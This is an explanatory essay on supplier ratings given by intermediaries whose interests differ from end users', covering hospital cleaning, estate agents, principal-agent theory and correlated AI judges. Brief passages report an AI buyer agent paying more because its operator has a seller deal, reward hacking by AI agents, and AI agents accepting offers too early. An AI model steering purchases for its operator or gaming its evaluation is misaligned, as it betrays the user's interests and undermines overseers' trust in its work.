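# Supplier ratings by intermediaries whose interests differ from the end user's

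## Who rates, who pays and who lives with the result

A supplier rating is a judgement of how well a firm delivers what it sells. Buyers use ratings to decide whom to hire next, so suppliers work to get good ones. The rating often comes from an intermediary, meaning a person, firm or AI agent that chooses or rates suppliers on someone else's behalf. Purchasing officers do this for hospitals and city governments, estate agents do it for people selling a home, and AI agents have begun to do it for shoppers. Intermediaries rate suppliers on what matters to them, which may differ from what the end user gets.

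Suppose a purchasing officer at a hospital grades the firms that clean its wards. The officer knows each firm through its invoices, phone calls and the occasional dispute. Firm A bills correctly, answers the phone and never asks to reopen the contract, so the officer gives it 5 out of 5. Firm B keeps asking for more staff hours on two busy wards and has queried three invoices, so the officer gives it a 3. Yet Firm B's wards may well be cleaner, which would matter a good deal to the patients, who have no reason to care about the invoices.

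The patients are the end users, who live with the result. The hospital is the client, because it employs the officer and pays the firm. The officer is the intermediary, and the cleaning firms are the suppliers. The officer goes by how smooth the working relationship is, which is the rater's proxy for the clean ward that the patient needs. Marketing textbooks divide the roles further. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Business Buying Behaviour* lists initiators, influencers, deciders, buyers, users and gatekeepers, and compares them to a committee of professors choosing textbooks that students then have to read.

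The client and the end user are sometimes the same person and sometimes not:

| Purchase | End user | Client | Intermediary | Supplier or offer judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cleaning | Patient | Hospital | Purchasing officer | Cleaning firm |
| Sale of a home | Home seller | Home seller | Estate agent | Buyers' offers |
| US drug benefits | Patient | Insurer or employer | Pharmacy benefit manager, which decides which drugs the plan covers | Drug manufacturer |
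| Online shopping | Human user | Human user | AI buyer agent | Online seller |

A home seller can compare the result with what they wanted and tell the agent so. In the hospital, the officer's interests can differ from the hospital's, and the hospital's can differ from the patient's, so even an officer who served the hospital perfectly would resolve only the first difference. Hospitals want clean wards but also want to keep cleaning costs down. *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (2017) examined both cost and cleanliness in 126 English hospital trusts, and linked outsourced cleaning with more infections by MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. Trusts that outsource may differ from the rest in other ways, so the link is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

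When an AI agent buys for a user, the user is both client and end user, but another party runs the agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, the legal duty to act for the benefit of the person they represent. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

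### Grades on paper and choices in practice

The officer's 5 out of 5 is an explicit rating, a recorded judgement of a supplier. If the officer writes nothing down but renews Firm A's contract and lets Firm B's lapse, that is an implicit rating, because only the choice shows the judgement.

A single ward can have several explicit ratings at once. NHS England's *National Standards of Healthcare Cleanliness 2025* (2025) set audit targets from 98 per cent for the riskiest hospital areas down to 75 per cent for the least risky, and require hospitals to display the result as stars. An area that meets its target earns five stars, and it loses about one star for every three points below. The stars average the work of everyone with cleaning duties, including cleaners, nurses and maintenance staff, and only the internal percentage scores separate these groups. A visitor therefore learns very little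 about the contractor from the stars. The officer grades the contractor separately, and somebody has to decide how much the audit should count in that grade compared with a run of late invoices. Patients can also take part in assessments. *Patient-Led Assessments of the Care Environment (PLACE), 2025* reports on inspections by teams in which members of the public make up at least half.

Most research on intermediaries concerns their choices and recommendations. The best-known example is from housing. The NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005) summarises work by Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson that compared how agents sell their own homes with how they sell their clients'. Fewer studies examine the scores that intermediaries write down, and the two kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A choice with money behind it is hard to fake, and it shows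 that the intermediary preferred one available option to another. The reason for the preference is less clear, since price, habit and a shortage of bidders can all lead to the same choice. It is also unclear whether the intermediary would have recorded the same preference on a form. An estate agent who nudges a client toward a quick sale might still give an honest written account of the buyer.

Later buyers read the recorded scores, but raters may hesitate to give a low one because it can start an argument. On the online marketplace eBay, recorded feedback differs widely from buyers' behaviour. The economist Steven Tadelis reports in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that the average eBay seller had 99.3 per cent positive feedback, and the median seller 100 per cent, while customer service received three times as many complaints as there were negative ratings. Chris Nosko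 and Tadelis then divided each seller's positive ratings by all of that seller's transactions, so that a buyer's silence counted against the seller. The average fell to 64 per cent. This measure was informative, because people who had bought from sellers with a higher percentage were more likely to shop on eBay again. Buyers on eBay mostly buy for themselves, so the finding shows a general weakness of recorded feedback and does not address ratings by intermediaries.

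### Not seeing, not valuing, and forging

A rating can fail the end user because the rater does not see the result or does not care about it, or because someone has forged the record. These problems need different fixes, but they look alike from outside because in each case the ward is badly cleaned and the cleaning firm is rated well.

Hospital cleaning is a good example of the first problem because dirt on surfaces is hard to see. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of visual inspection, practices observation and aerobic colony count*, checked 569 samples from frequently touched surfaces in a Taiwanese intensive care unit. They found that 90.5 per cent passed by bacterial count but only 73.3 per cent passed visual inspection, and the visual results did not correlate with the counts. Visual inspection was too strict in that unit, but it can also be too lenient. *The role of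 ATP bioluminescence in monitoring surface hygiene in hospital settings*, a review of a light-based test for organic residue, describes research in which visual inspection frequently overestimated cleanliness. Better instruments would help any rater who wants an accurate result. English hospitals have relied heavily on visual inspection. *New frontiers in healthcare environmental hygiene* describes their audits as visual and subjective, whereas the German standard also covers microbiological tests.

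Sellers can forge ratings without an intermediary. Tadelis describes a comparison of hotel reviews on travel sites where anyone can post with reviews on sites where only paying guests can. Extreme ratings were more common on the open sites, especially for hotels with nearby competitors, which is consistent with hotels praising themselves and complaining about their rivals. Other researchers documented a centralised trade in fake seller reputations on the Chinese marketplace Alibaba. Platforms can fight forgery by checking that each rating comes from a real customer.

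Neither repair helps when the rater sees the result but gives it little weight. A purchasing officer who lacked only information will change the grades when shown the bacterial counts, but one who goes by invoices will leave Firm A at 5. This is the characteristic weakness of ratings by intermediaries. It is also the hardest to detect, because an auditor who checks the record will find nothing wrong with it: the record is genuine, and the rater is a real customer who has the facts. In practice, this problem is hard to separate from not seeing the result, since few people look for facts that would not change their verdict.

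Kickbacks, which a supplier pays to an intermediary in return for business, are an example of the failure to value the result. They may be illegal, and the intermediary may lie about them, but the intermediary's choice still accurately reflects what it valued.

### How the intermediary's incentives arise

In economics, the principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who carries out a task (the agent) to act in the interest of the person who delegated it (the principal). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the economics prize to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains the problem with car insurance. A driver with full cover may grow careless. This matters only if the driver's interests differ from the insurer's and the insurer cannot observe everything the driver does. Full insurance would do no harm if drivers took the same care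 whatever their cover, or if the insurer could see every careless act and refuse to pay for it.

Both conditions hold for the purchasing officer. Every dispute with a cleaning firm takes up an afternoon of the officer's time, while an infection on the ward harms patients. And the hospital cannot easily tell whether a contract runs smoothly because the firm is good or because the officer has stopped asking questions.

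Even without a bonus or bribe, a purchasing officer who hopes for promotion will attend to whatever superiors notice. Holmström showed in 1982 that concern for a future salary can motivate an employee whose present pay does not depend on performance. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom added that people with several tasks tend to favour the ones that are easy to measure. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who spends too little time on creativity and independent thinking. For a purchasing officer, the measurable tasks are savings and invoices closed on time. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, weak incentives, even a fixed salary, may produce a better balance of effort. That would remove the incentive to favour the measured tasks, but an officer on a fixed salary would still prefer to avoid extra work.

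A buyer's interests can differ from the end user's simply because of how the buyer's job is defined. According to McGraw Hill's *Purchasing and Procurement*, companies once treated purchasing as a service to manufacturing and other internal departments, and did not hold it responsible for understanding what the end customer needed. A buyer could therefore do everything the job required and still rate suppliers by standards that did not reflect customers' needs.

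In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), the management scholar Steven Kerr describes an American insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This missed many overpayments, because customers who received too much often kept quiet, while those who received too little complained. The company also tracked how many claims the clerks paid within two days, which discouraged them from taking the time to ask a doctor about an unclear claim. New clerks soon learned the office rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" The accuracy figures would mislead the company even if its clerks were honest and good at their work.

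Another of Kerr's examples is closer to supplier ratings. Firms seldom check whether an outside consultant's programme was worth its price, because the staff who would check are often the ones who persuaded top management to buy it, and they collect success stories instead. Kerr chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so they show that such arrangements exist but not how common they are.

The officer was honest in the same way when giving Firm A a 5, because the firm was easy to deal with. But the score would mislead a colleague at another hospital who read it as a rating of the firm's work on the wards.

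### From one grade to what suppliers work on

Purchasing consortia and online platforms combine most grades into a reputation score for each supplier, which guides later buyers. Averaging evens out individual officers' moods, but it cannot remove a preference that most of them share. If officers at twenty hospitals all favor prompt invoicing, the score will be a fairly precise measure of how promptly a supplier invoices.

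Later buyers act on the rating. Research that Tadelis reviews found that an eBay seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5 per cent into a decline of 8 per cent. In a field experiment selling identical postcards, an account with a long, good record earned about 8 per cent more than a new one.

Suppliers anticipate this and change what they do today. In Tadelis's simplest model, an unscrupulous seller receives $15 for an item that costs $5 to ship. If he keeps the money and sends nothing, he makes $15 but loses the buyer, whereas if he ships the item, he makes $10 and can still take another $15 next month. Honesty in the first month is therefore at least as profitable if he values next month's dollar at a third of today's or more. The buyer in this model receives the goods and so punishes the seller for the right thing. If a purchasing officer took the buyer's place, the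 seller would have the same incentive to avoid whatever the officer would punish, whether or not it mattered to the end user.

Suppliers can respond strongly to a score. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies Acea, the utility that supplies Rome with power and water, after it announced that past performance would count for a quarter of the points when contractors bid for work on its electricity grid. Compliance with the safety and quality items that Acea audited rose from 25 to 90 per cent, and it rose more on items that carried more weight in the score. Acea's customers also gained, through fewer and shorter power cuts, because auditors had based the score on 136 checks of the work itself. A cleaning firm scored on purchasing officers' impressions has an equally good reason to respond, but its sensible response is to hire a better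 account manager before another cleaner.

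## How the rater's values limit what a score can tell the end user

When the purchasing officer gave Firm A a 5, the grade mixed two things, and simple arithmetic shows how much the mixture can cost the patient. Suppose cleaning firms differ in quality, q, meaning how clean they keep the wards, and in ease of dealing, e, meaning how little trouble they give the purchasing office. Measure both in standard deviations from the average firm, so that each has a variance of 1, and assume that they vary independently. The officer's score is

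s = 0.8e + 0.6q

This officer cares about clean wards, but somewhat more about a quiet week. The patient cares only about q. The weights are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them. Their squares add up to 1, so the score also has a variance of 1.

The correlation between score and cleaning quality is then 0.6. Its square is 0.36, so differences in cleaning account for 36 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences in ease account for the other 64 per cent. If a firm scores 2 points above average, a reader should expect its cleaning to be 1.2 above average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 around that estimate.

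Another hospital now picks the highest-scoring of ten firms. If quality and ease follow the normal bell curve, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on whatever scale the hospital ranks by. With a perfect score of quality, its patients would therefore get a cleaner whose quality averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With the officer's score, that average is 0.6 × 1.54, or 0.92, which is about what they would get if the hospital chose the best cleaner out of three or four firms. The winning firm will also average 1.23 standard deviations above the mean in how easy it is to deal with, so the second hospital's purchasing office will probably be happy with it and add another high score.

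### Noise and shared preferences

Real ratings also contain noise, because officers have bad weeks and forget phone calls. If each rating includes an independent random error with a variance of 1, the average of n ratings correlates with quality at 0.6/√(1 + 1/n). This correlation is 0.42 for a single rating and rises toward 0.6 as ratings accumulate, but never exceeds it.

The limit comes from the fact that all the officers like the same irrelevant thing. Suppose instead that each officer has a private taste, one for friendly managers, another for tidy invoices, a third for firms with local offices, and that these tastes are unrelated to each other. Each officer's rating is then as poor a guide to quality as before, but the tastes cancel out in the average:

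| Ratings averaged | Officers share one taste for ease | Each officer has a separate taste | Raters value only quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Correlation between the average rating and quality, with the same noise in every rating.*

One careless rating from someone who values only quality (0.71) is a better guide for the patient than a thousand ratings from officers who share a preference for ease. The usual check on a rating system would not detect this problem. If a purchasing consortium split forty officers into two groups of twenty and compared the groups' average scores, the averages would correlate at 0.95, and the consortium might take this as proof that its scores reflected quality.

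Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of raters, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the raters' errors. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many raters there are. Among the officers who share a taste, the part of each rating unrelated to quality has a variance of 1.64, of which 0.64 is common to all of them, so ρ is 0.64/1.64, or 0.39. Nine such officers are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and any number of them are equivalent to at most 2.6.

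*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether AI models that grade text make the same errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their majority answer was treated as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On the main set of 1,000 questions, their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the majority vote and that figure, even when they used the correct answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one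 such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

Accurate raters can still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model, which come from three competing companies. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Even so, the GPT, Claude and Grok panel had the more accurate majority vote, 93.3 per cent against 91.5, so adding independent raters helps only if they are accurate enough. Polling one model repeatedly adds very little independent evidence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among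 votes from the same small Qwen model.

The models shared mistakes that someone with the right answers could in principle correct through training. Officers who share a preference for ease create the same statistical problem, but giving them the right answers would not change their scores.

### What suppliers do about the score

So far the firms' performance has been fixed. Now suppose each point of score is worth p to the firm in future business, and let e and q stand for what the firm produces by its own effort. This effort costs ½(e² + q²), so each further improvement costs more than the last. The firm keeps improving until the next step would cost more than it earns, which happens at e = 0.8p and q = 0.6p, for a total cost of ½p². If the score counted only quality, the firm would spend the same amount and deliver q = p. The patient gets 60 per cent of the quality that the same money could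 have bought, because 64 per cent of the money has gone into being pleasant to the purchasing office.

At the Roman utility Acea, contractors improved most on the safety items that carried the most weight in the score, which fits the prediction that suppliers put more effort into items with more weight.

Buyers should attach less money to this distorted score than to a pure quality score. Suppose a unit of quality is worth 1 to patients, and hospitals eventually pay for suppliers' efforts through higher prices. If buyers attach a reward of p to the distorted score, the net benefit is 0.6p − ½p², which peaks at 0.18 when p is 0.6. With a pure quality score, the best reward is p = 1 and the net benefit is 0.5. The distorted score therefore yields at most 36 per cent of the possible benefit. If p rises above 1.2, suppliers spend more on the score than the extra quality is worth.

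*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) credits the economist George Baker with a similar conclusion, that an employer does best to weaken incentives when its accounts put the wrong weights on different contributions to profit. In a 2002 paper on distorted performance measures, Baker described the distortion as the angle between what a measure rewards and what the principal values. For the officer's score, the cosine of that angle is 0.6, equal to the correlation.

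The calculation is optimistic about the patient's outcome in one respect, because it assumes the firm can improve its cleaning and its customer relations separately. A firm with one good supervisor has to decide whether she spends Tuesday morning on the ward or in the purchasing office. Adding a term c·e·q to the firm's cost accounts for this tradeoff by making each task more expensive as the firm works more on the other. Quality becomes p(0.6 − 0.8c)/(1 − c²), which falls from 0.6p to 0.27p when c is 0.5, and to zero when c is 0.75. When c is above 0.75, a larger reward for the score draws effort away from cleaning that the firm would otherwise have done out of pride or habit.

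Holmström and Milgrom concentrate on the extreme case, where the agent divides attention among tasks and only the total is tiring. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a home and can check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If a job done without any such care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. Under a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to work up to a point and will divide the time as the owner asks, but any bonus for punctuality would shift all of the contractor's attention to finishing on time. Holmström and Milgrom think this is why such bonuses are unusual in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

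A sufficiently distorted score may therefore be worse for the hospital than no score. This assumes that the supplier does some good work without a reward, but a cleaning company on a thin margin may do less of it than a builder who takes pride in a kitchen.

The same reasoning applies when the supplier is software. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats the training of an AI agent as a multitask problem in which the evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter. It argues that coverage shrinks toward zero as agents gain more tools, because the number of things that can go well or badly grows much faster than the number of tests. Developers have one advantage over hospitals, because they can often inspect the scoring model directly and predict which qualities an agent will neglect, whereas an officer's weights are not written down.

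### When the supplier pays the rater

Replace ease of dealing with a payment, t, from the supplier to the intermediary:

s = 0.6q + 0.8t

If payments are unrelated to quality, nothing changes and the correlation is still 0.6. A taste for cash does exactly as much damage as an equally strong taste for tidy invoices. The difference is that payments may well be related to quality. A poor supplier might pay because it cannot win business any other way, or a good one might pay because it earns more on each sale. If r is the correlation between payment and quality, the score correlates with quality at (0.6 + 0.8r)/√(1 + 0.96r):

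| Correlation between payment and quality | Correlation between score and quality |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.33 |
| −0.75 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |

Below −0.75, higher scores predict lower quality. At −0.9, a hospital that chose the highest-scored of ten suppliers would get quality half a standard deviation below average.

It takes a strong negative relation to get there, and economic theory gives some reason to doubt that one is typical. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who knows better than the customer which of two products suits that customer. Both producers pay the adviser a commission on each sale. The adviser also cares about suitability, because of conscience, possible fines or future business. Call the products X and Y, and let w be how much more a suitable sale is worth to the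 adviser than an unsuitable one. The adviser recommends X whenever the probability that X is the better match is at least

½ − (commission on X − commission on Y)/2w

Suppose w is $100, X pays $30 and Y pays $10. The threshold is then 40 per cent, so the adviser will recommend X to some customers for whom Y is probably better. If both producers paid the same amount, whether $30 or $300, the threshold would return to 50 per cent, as if neither paid. Only the difference between commissions distorts the recommendation. When the two producers have the same costs, competition leads them to pay the same amount, even if the adviser cares very little about the customer and the commissions are large.

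When producers' costs differ, the lower-cost producer has a higher margin, pays advisers a larger commission and sells more. A large commission can therefore indicate an efficient producer, and some steering toward that producer saves resources. Inderst and Ottaviani find that requiring advisers to disclose commissions lowers both producers' commissions, but the efficient producer's falls more. Disclosure does harm if the adviser cares a great deal about suitability, because the efficient producer was already selling too little. It helps if the adviser cares little about suitability, because the efficient producer was selling too much.

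These gains and losses are totals across all parties. In the model, producers set prices equal to the customer's full expected benefit, so the customer is no better off when efficiency improves. Customers in the model also know about commissions and allow for them, which readers of a published score may not. A low-cost producer is also not necessarily a good one. The theory shows that payment need not go with poor quality, but data are needed to tell whether it does in a particular market, such as drugs with manufacturer rebates.

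### When the gap does no harm

The formula for payments also applies to ease of dealing, and the lower half of the table shows when an officer's preference for it is nearly harmless. A well-run company may both send correct invoices and train its cleaners properly. If ease and quality correlate at 0.9 across firms, the officer can grade mainly by invoices and still rank firms almost as the patients would. The preference also stops mattering if firms do not differ in ease. If every supplier had to bill through the same automated portal, no firm could raise its score with tidy invoices, and any remaining differences in score would come from something else, possibly the cleaning.

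Some kinds of trouble, however, are part of doing the job well. Firm B irritated the officer by asking for more staff hours on two busy wards. If conscientious firms generally make more such requests, ease and quality are negatively correlated. If that correlation were −0.5, the score's correlation with quality would be only 0.28.

A favourable relation between officers' scores and cleaning quality may also not last. Suppose a hospital finds from old records that firms which are easy to deal with also tend to clean well, and starts to award contracts on officers' scores. Firms then have a reason to become easier to deal with without cleaning any better. The old records are a poor guide to firms that do this, because they cover firms whose invoicing and cleaning both depended on good management.

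### What a reader can correct

A reader can often undo a bias that is known and constant. If every officer grades one point too generously, the ranking of firms stays the same, and the reader can subtract a point to get the true level. If officers add a point only for firms from their own town, a reader who knows the addresses can subtract that too.

Subtracting a rater's known bias from its score works as long as the rater does not respond to the subtraction. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when both know that their interests differ and lying carries no penalty. Suppose a ward's cleanliness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the rater wants readers to believe a figure 10 points higher than the truth. The rater adds 10 if readers accept exact figures, 20 if they subtract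 10, and so on, until exact figures carry no information.

The rater can remain credible by using a cruder scale with only two grades, "below 30" and "30 and above". Readers who hear the lower grade will guess 15, the middle of its range, and readers who hear the upper grade will guess 65. When a ward's true score is exactly 30, the rater would like readers to believe 40, which is equally far from both guesses. For any dirtier ward, the lower grade brings readers closer to what the rater wants them to believe, and for any cleaner ward the upper grade does. The rater therefore has no reason to lie, but readers get less detail, and 70 per cent of wards receive the same top grade.

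The closer the rater's interests are to the reader's, the more grades the rater can credibly use. With a bias of 1 point the rater can use seven grades, and with a bias of 5 points three, but with a bias of 25 points or more the reader should not believe any of them. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, messages always fall into coarse categories like these, and that, with some further assumptions, receivers do better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in part of the proof and repaired it without changing the theorem. Crawford and Sobel's model fits an officer who wants a favourite firm to win its next contract better than one who fills in a form for the hospital's own files and never thinks about who else might read it. The second officer is closer to the simple case, where the reader can correct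 the score by subtracting the bias.

A missing dimension is harder to correct for than a constant bias, even when the rater is sincere. Suppose the reader knows that the officer's weights are 0.8 for ease and 0.6 for quality, and sees a score of 1.4. The firm could be one standard deviation above average in both, or it could be an average cleaner that is exceptionally easy to deal with, at e = 1.75. Both firms would score exactly 1.4, so the reader can't tell them apart by averaging scores or knowing the weights.

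To judge quality from a score, the reader needs information on whatever else affects it. A hospital with independent records of billing errors and disputes could estimate e and subtract 0.8e from the average score, leaving the part that reflects quality. If it knew e exactly, the adjusted average of twenty ratings would correlate with quality at 0.94, up from 0.59. Publishing separate scores for ease and quality would serve the same purpose if officers could judge the two separately. To correct for payments, the reader would need to know who paid and how much.

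Pooling several results into one can do harm even when nobody has a conflicting interest. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models a series of customers who check firms before buying and learn from the results of earlier customers' checks. An AI agent looking for a caterer might ask about a date and about a guest's dietary restriction. If the platform records only that the caterer failed the check, later customers cannot tell whether it was busy that day or unable to cook the meal. More thorough checks help everyone when the platform records each answer separately and a single fee covers all the checks. But the paper constructs markets with pooled results in which more thorough checks leave later customers worse off. Different kinds of failure count alike in these markets, so customers give up too early on firms that would have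 suited many of them.

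## Raters who gain from a quick deal

When a buyer makes an offer on a house, the owner usually asks the estate agent whether to accept it or wait for a better one. The agent's advice is an implicit rating of the offer, and the agent has a financial stake in the owner's decision. In the United States, agents have typically taken 6 per cent of the sale price, split evenly between the owner's agent, called the listing agent, and the buyer's agent. The listing agent gives about half of that 3 per cent to the agency. If the house sells for an extra $10,000, the owner gains $9,400 and the listing agent gains about $150.

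Each week a house is on the market, the agent spends time and money on advertising, viewings and negotiations. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) uses an illustrative cost of $200 a week. Since the agent keeps 1.5 per cent of any increase in the price, waiting another week pays only if it raises the price by more than $13,333. For the owner of a $300,000 house, that would be a gain of over 4 per cent in a week. An agent who thought only of income would therefore recommend today's offer even if an offer $13,000 higher were guaranteed in a week.

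Doubling the agent's share does not close the gap. RE/MAX agents pay their agency a fixed fee and keep their full commission, which lowers the break-even point to $6,667. Henry Munneke and Abdullah Yavas found no difference in price or selling time between RE/MAX agents and others, but their sample was small and RE/MAX probably attracts unusually productive agents.

Owners may know that the agent gains from a quick deal and still follow the agent's advice, because the agent knows the local market better. In Levitt and Syverson's theory, the agent can credibly say only "accept" or "reject", so the advice is as coarse as the grades in Crawford and Sobel's model.

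### How estate agents sell their own homes

Estate agents also sell their own houses, and then they keep nearly all of any extra $10,000. Levitt and Syverson compared these sales with the sales that agents handled for clients. They used about 98,000 sales of single-family homes in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, of which some 3,300 were agents' own. On the same block, agents' homes sold for $48,445 more on average and took 15 days longer. Much of that difference arose because agents live in larger and newer houses, so Levitt and Syverson added controls step by step:

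| Held constant | Extra price for agents' own homes | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| City, year and size of the house | 4.8% | 16.9 |
| Also age, style, materials and fittings | 4.2% | 11.0 |
| Also words in the listing, such as "granite" | 3.8% | 10.3 |
| Also the city block | 3.7% | 9.5 |

For the median house, which sold for $208,000, 3.7 per cent is about $7,700. To get that extra money for a client, the agent would have had to work another nine or ten days. That would have cost the agent about $270, assuming $200 a week, and earned $115 in commission. The owner would have received about $7,200 of the extra money.

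If agents exploit what they know, the gap between the prices they get for their own homes and for clients' homes should be wider where clients know less. On blocks with very varied houses, where a neighbour's sale tells an owner little, agents got 4.3 per cent more for their own homes, compared with 2.3 per cent on the most uniform blocks. The gap also fell from 4.9 per cent in 1992–1995 to 2.9 per cent in 2000–2002, as sale prices became available online. Differences in selling time follow roughly the same pattern, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that they vary between types of block or between periods.

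A buyer without an agent doubles the listing agent's commission and is probably easier to overcharge. Agents who sold their own homes got 1.9 per cent more from these buyers than from buyers with agents, but clients' homes sold for the same price either way. Levitt and Syverson suggest that agents bargain hard with uninformed buyers when selling their own homes, but avoid risking a double commission when selling for a client.

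Ronald Rutherford, Thomas Springer and Abdullah Yavas found a similar gap for condominiums, where agents got 3 to 7 per cent more for their own units than for their clients'. Flats in one building are more alike than detached houses, so hidden differences in quality are less likely to explain the gap. But studies differ on whether agent-owned homes take longer to sell.

### Other explanations for the price gap

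Agents' houses may have sold for more because they were better houses. Levitt and Syverson reply that a more attractive house should also sell faster, whereas agents' houses sold more slowly. Their own estimates weaken this reply, because some desirable features evidently go with a slower sale. Houses with "granite" in the listing sold for about 9 per cent more and took 12 days longer, while "immaculate" ones sold for about 2 per cent more and took 13 days less. When Levitt and Syverson compared only sales by the same agent, the gap between agents' and clients' houses shrank to 2.9 per cent in price and 6.5 days in time to sale.

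The main challenge comes from Liu, Nowak and Smith's *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2018), which studied sales in Atlanta and Phoenix. Levitt and Syverson had picked 61 words and phrases from listings by hand. Liu, Nowak and Smith used a statistical procedure to find words in the listings that predicted either the price or whether an agent owned the house, and it kept about 600 in each city. Many of the words that marked agents' houses described small improvements, such as new paint or new appliances. Before the researchers controlled for the words, agents' homes sold for 3.3 per cent more in Atlanta and 4.1 per cent more in Phoenix. Afterwards the gap was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta and was 1.7 per cent in Phoenix. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among houses, the original gap came back, so the reduction did not come merely from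 adding hundreds of variables.

A gap that is not statistically significant may still exist. When the Atlanta analysis compared houses within the same census tract, the estimate was 1.7 per cent, too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the original 3.3. Controlling for fresh paint may also remove part of the effect being measured, if agents repaint their own homes before selling but do not advise clients to. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues found that the unadjusted gap grew in both cities over the years they studied, while property websites were giving owners more information. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gap reflects clients' lack of information.

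Levitt and Syverson doubt that agents' greater patience explains the gap, because a client would need to discount the future at an implausible 140 per cent a year to turn down a 3.7 per cent higher price and sell 9.5 days sooner. If the true gap were only the 1.7 per cent from Phoenix, with the same delay, the rate would be about 65 per cent. That is still far above the 20 per cent that Levitt and Syverson treat as extremely high, but it leaves more room for patience to explain some of the gap. Agents might also work harder when they sell their own homes, which could raise the price but should also shorten the sale.

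Some clients are not ordinary families but banks that have repossessed a house and may accept a low price to be rid of it. Including them widens the gap between agents' sales of their own homes and their sales of clients' homes, but this explains very little of it. Levitt and Syverson dropped about 15,000 homes whose listings contained words such as "foreclosure" or "as-is", and still found a gap of 3.6 per cent in price and 9.2 days on the market. Liu and colleagues excluded bank-owned and foreclosed homes from the start. When they also removed vacant and rented homes, the price gap before controlling for the words in the listings was still 2.9 per cent in Atlanta and 3.6 per cent in Phoenix.

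A later study, *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, estimates that sellers with an estate agent's licence got a premium of about 1.6 per cent, or $3,200. Spouses, siblings and parents of licence holders got about the same. Better houses could fully explain this only if agents' relatives owned them too, and it seems more likely that agents share what they know with people they care about. The premium was larger for sellers with training in property valuation and smaller where public records were informative, as we would expect if it came from better information.

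Together, the later estimates make a gap of 1 to 2 per cent more believable than one of 3.7 per cent. Even at 1.5 per cent, the owner of a $208,000 house loses about $2,900 after commission, while the listing agent loses only $47.

These researchers all inferred agents' advice from prices and dates, so they cannot tell whether an agent praised a weak offer or set the asking price too low at the start. Thomas Hubbard's research on vehicle emission tests in California, which Levitt and Syverson cite, comes closer to studying recorded ratings, although the ratings were for cars rather than suppliers. Inspectors tended to pass cars, even though they could have earned money by repairing the failures, because lenient inspectors got more repeat business.

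### AI agents that take the first offer

An AI buyer agent earns no commission, but it may still accept a deal too early. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers, who wanted Mexican food or a building contractor, and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's agent could search for businesses and write to them. The businesses' agents replied with proposals listing items and prices, and the customer's agent paid for one.

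The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, a complete order at $16 scored $24. The same food at the same price, from a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer had asked for, scored minus $16. The agents had instructions to meet all the requirements at the lowest price, so a quick deal had no value in itself.

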